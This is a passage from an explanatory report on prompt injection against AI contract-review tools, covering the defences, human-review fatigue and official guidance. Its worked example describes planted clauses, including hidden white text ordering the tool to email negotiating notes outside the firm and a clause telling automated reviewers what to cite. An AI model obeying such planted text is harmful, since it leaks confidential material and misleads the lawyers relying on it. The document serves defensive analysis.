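A model from another developer should provide a more independent check, especially against gradient-based attack text, which often fails on unrelated models. It may help less against a false plain-English statement that all service terms are in a side letter, because any model might treat it as true.

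### One question from upload to lawyer

Suppose a customer sends a draft contract to a software company. Clause 14 requires 99.9% uptime and sets a penalty for each failure. The company's lawyer asks an AI tool whether the contract contains service-level commitments. The right answer is yes, but the customer would benefit from a "no" because the company might then sign without negotiating the penalty.

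The customer has planted three texts in the draft. White text contains an instruction for the tool to email the company's negotiating notes to an outside address. Clause 31 promises only reasonable efforts and includes an instruction for automated reviewers to cite nothing else on service levels. Clause 32 falsely states that both sides' lawyers have confirmed there are no service-level commitments. The table shows how each safeguard would probably perform, based on separate studies, because no known test has run them all together on contracts.

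| Safeguard | White-text order to email notes | Clause 31, which dictates the citation | Clause 32, the false confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the visible page with the extracted text | Catches it | Misses it, because the clause is visible | Misses it, because the clause is visible |
| Specialised filter | May catch it | Usually misses it | Almost always misses it |
| Strong language model as a filter | Probably catches it | Probably catches it | Sometimes catches it |
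| No email access while reading | Blocks the email even if the model obeys | No effect | No effect |
| Word-for-word check of the quotation | No effect | Passes it, because the quotation is real | Passes it, because the quotation is real |
| Text search for service-level terms | No effect | Finds clause 14 | Finds clause 14 |
| Second model | No effect on the email | May find clause 14 | May find clause 14 or believe the claim |

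How the answer is displayed strongly affects whether the lawyer catches a mistake. A busy lawyer may accept a "no" with a neat quotation from clause 31, but can correct it in seconds if the screen also shows clause 14 and marks the conflict.

The problem is harder to catch when the draft has no uptime figure and clause 14 only requires the company to meet "the standards in Schedule 4". If Schedule 4 is in a separate file that nobody uploaded, the search finds nothing, and even a second model that hasn't been fooled may answer "no". Only a lawyer who reads clause 14 and asks for the schedule would notice.

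### Tired reviewers and repeated alerts

Human review is the usual last safeguard, but people approve things without reading them. In the ToolFence paper, Li, Cao and Xiao cite evidence that users accept the vast majority of permission requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

Users will probably pay more attention to each approval request if they get fewer of them. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of control. The tool could open a file without approval, ask for a quick confirmation before moving one within the user's workspace, and require stronger approval before sending anything outside it. Their scheme covers only actions, so a wrong answer would not trigger a request.

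Filters create a similar burden. At PIGuard's false positive rate on the private contracts in the contract study, a firm that reviews 5,000 clean contracts a year would get about 430 false alarms. If each took ten minutes to check, lawyers would spend about 72 hours a year on them, and would probably stop checking carefully long before the end.

Heimann and colleagues recommend that a flag alert a lawyer instead of blocking the review, but note that frequent false alarms weaken this safeguard. An attacker can also trigger blocking deliberately. In the AgentDyn tests, the software discarded a tool's entire output whenever Prompt Guard 2 detected an injection. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 60% of tasks without an attack but only 21% under attack. A counterparty who wanted to delay a deal could likewise plant an obvious instruction to make the filter stop the review.

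The best response to a flag depends on which harm it might prevent. Software should automatically hold back emails, edits and other actions, since a short delay usually does little harm and a leak may be irreversible. It should let the review continue but show the flagged passage beside any answer it could affect. If no lawyer would normally check the result, as when software approves routine contracts by itself, the software should send the flagged contract to a lawyer.

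### Official and professional advice

The most direct official advice comes from an NCSC blog post of December 2025. In it, David C calls the comparison with databases that inspired StruQ dangerous, because a language model can't enforce the separation between instructions and data as a database can. David C therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that people without authority can trick into using its authority for them.

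The post recommends limiting the system's actions with ordinary code and logging enough to spot suspicious activity, including failed attempts to use tools. It warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. David C writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

Advice for judges puts more weight on personal responsibility. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers England and Wales, defines white text and explains that it can manipulate language models. A passage quoted in Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* says this possibility highlights judges' responsibility for anything produced in their name. The passage makes clear who is accountable, but a judge still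 needs software or a printout to find the hidden text.

Bar bodies have concentrated on unreliable output. Internet For Lawyers (2026), which keeps a list of US state bar opinions, names competence, confidentiality and checking outputs for accuracy as common themes. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also covers AI agents, at the request of the state's Supreme Court. A duty to check outputs helps against planted text only if the lawyer compares them with the original document, because a clear summary with real citations can still omit a clause.

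Lee and Wood advise firms to screen documents on arrival instead of relying on reviewing the output, because a reviewer can't tell from the output whose instructions the model followed. That is true, but a lawyer can still catch a wrong answer by comparing it with the contract. Lee and Wood also suggest ranking tools by what they can execute, and asking vendors what they remove from uploaded files, what they flag and where they record it.

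Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* explains that the company's CoCounsel assistant processes imported Word and PDF files with optical character recognition, so white text should never reach the model. The company's standard is "Flag it, show it, let the human decide." Character recognition alone doesn't meet that standard, because it drops the hidden text without telling the lawyer it was there. It also passes every visible clause to the model, including any that the other side wrote to mislead it.
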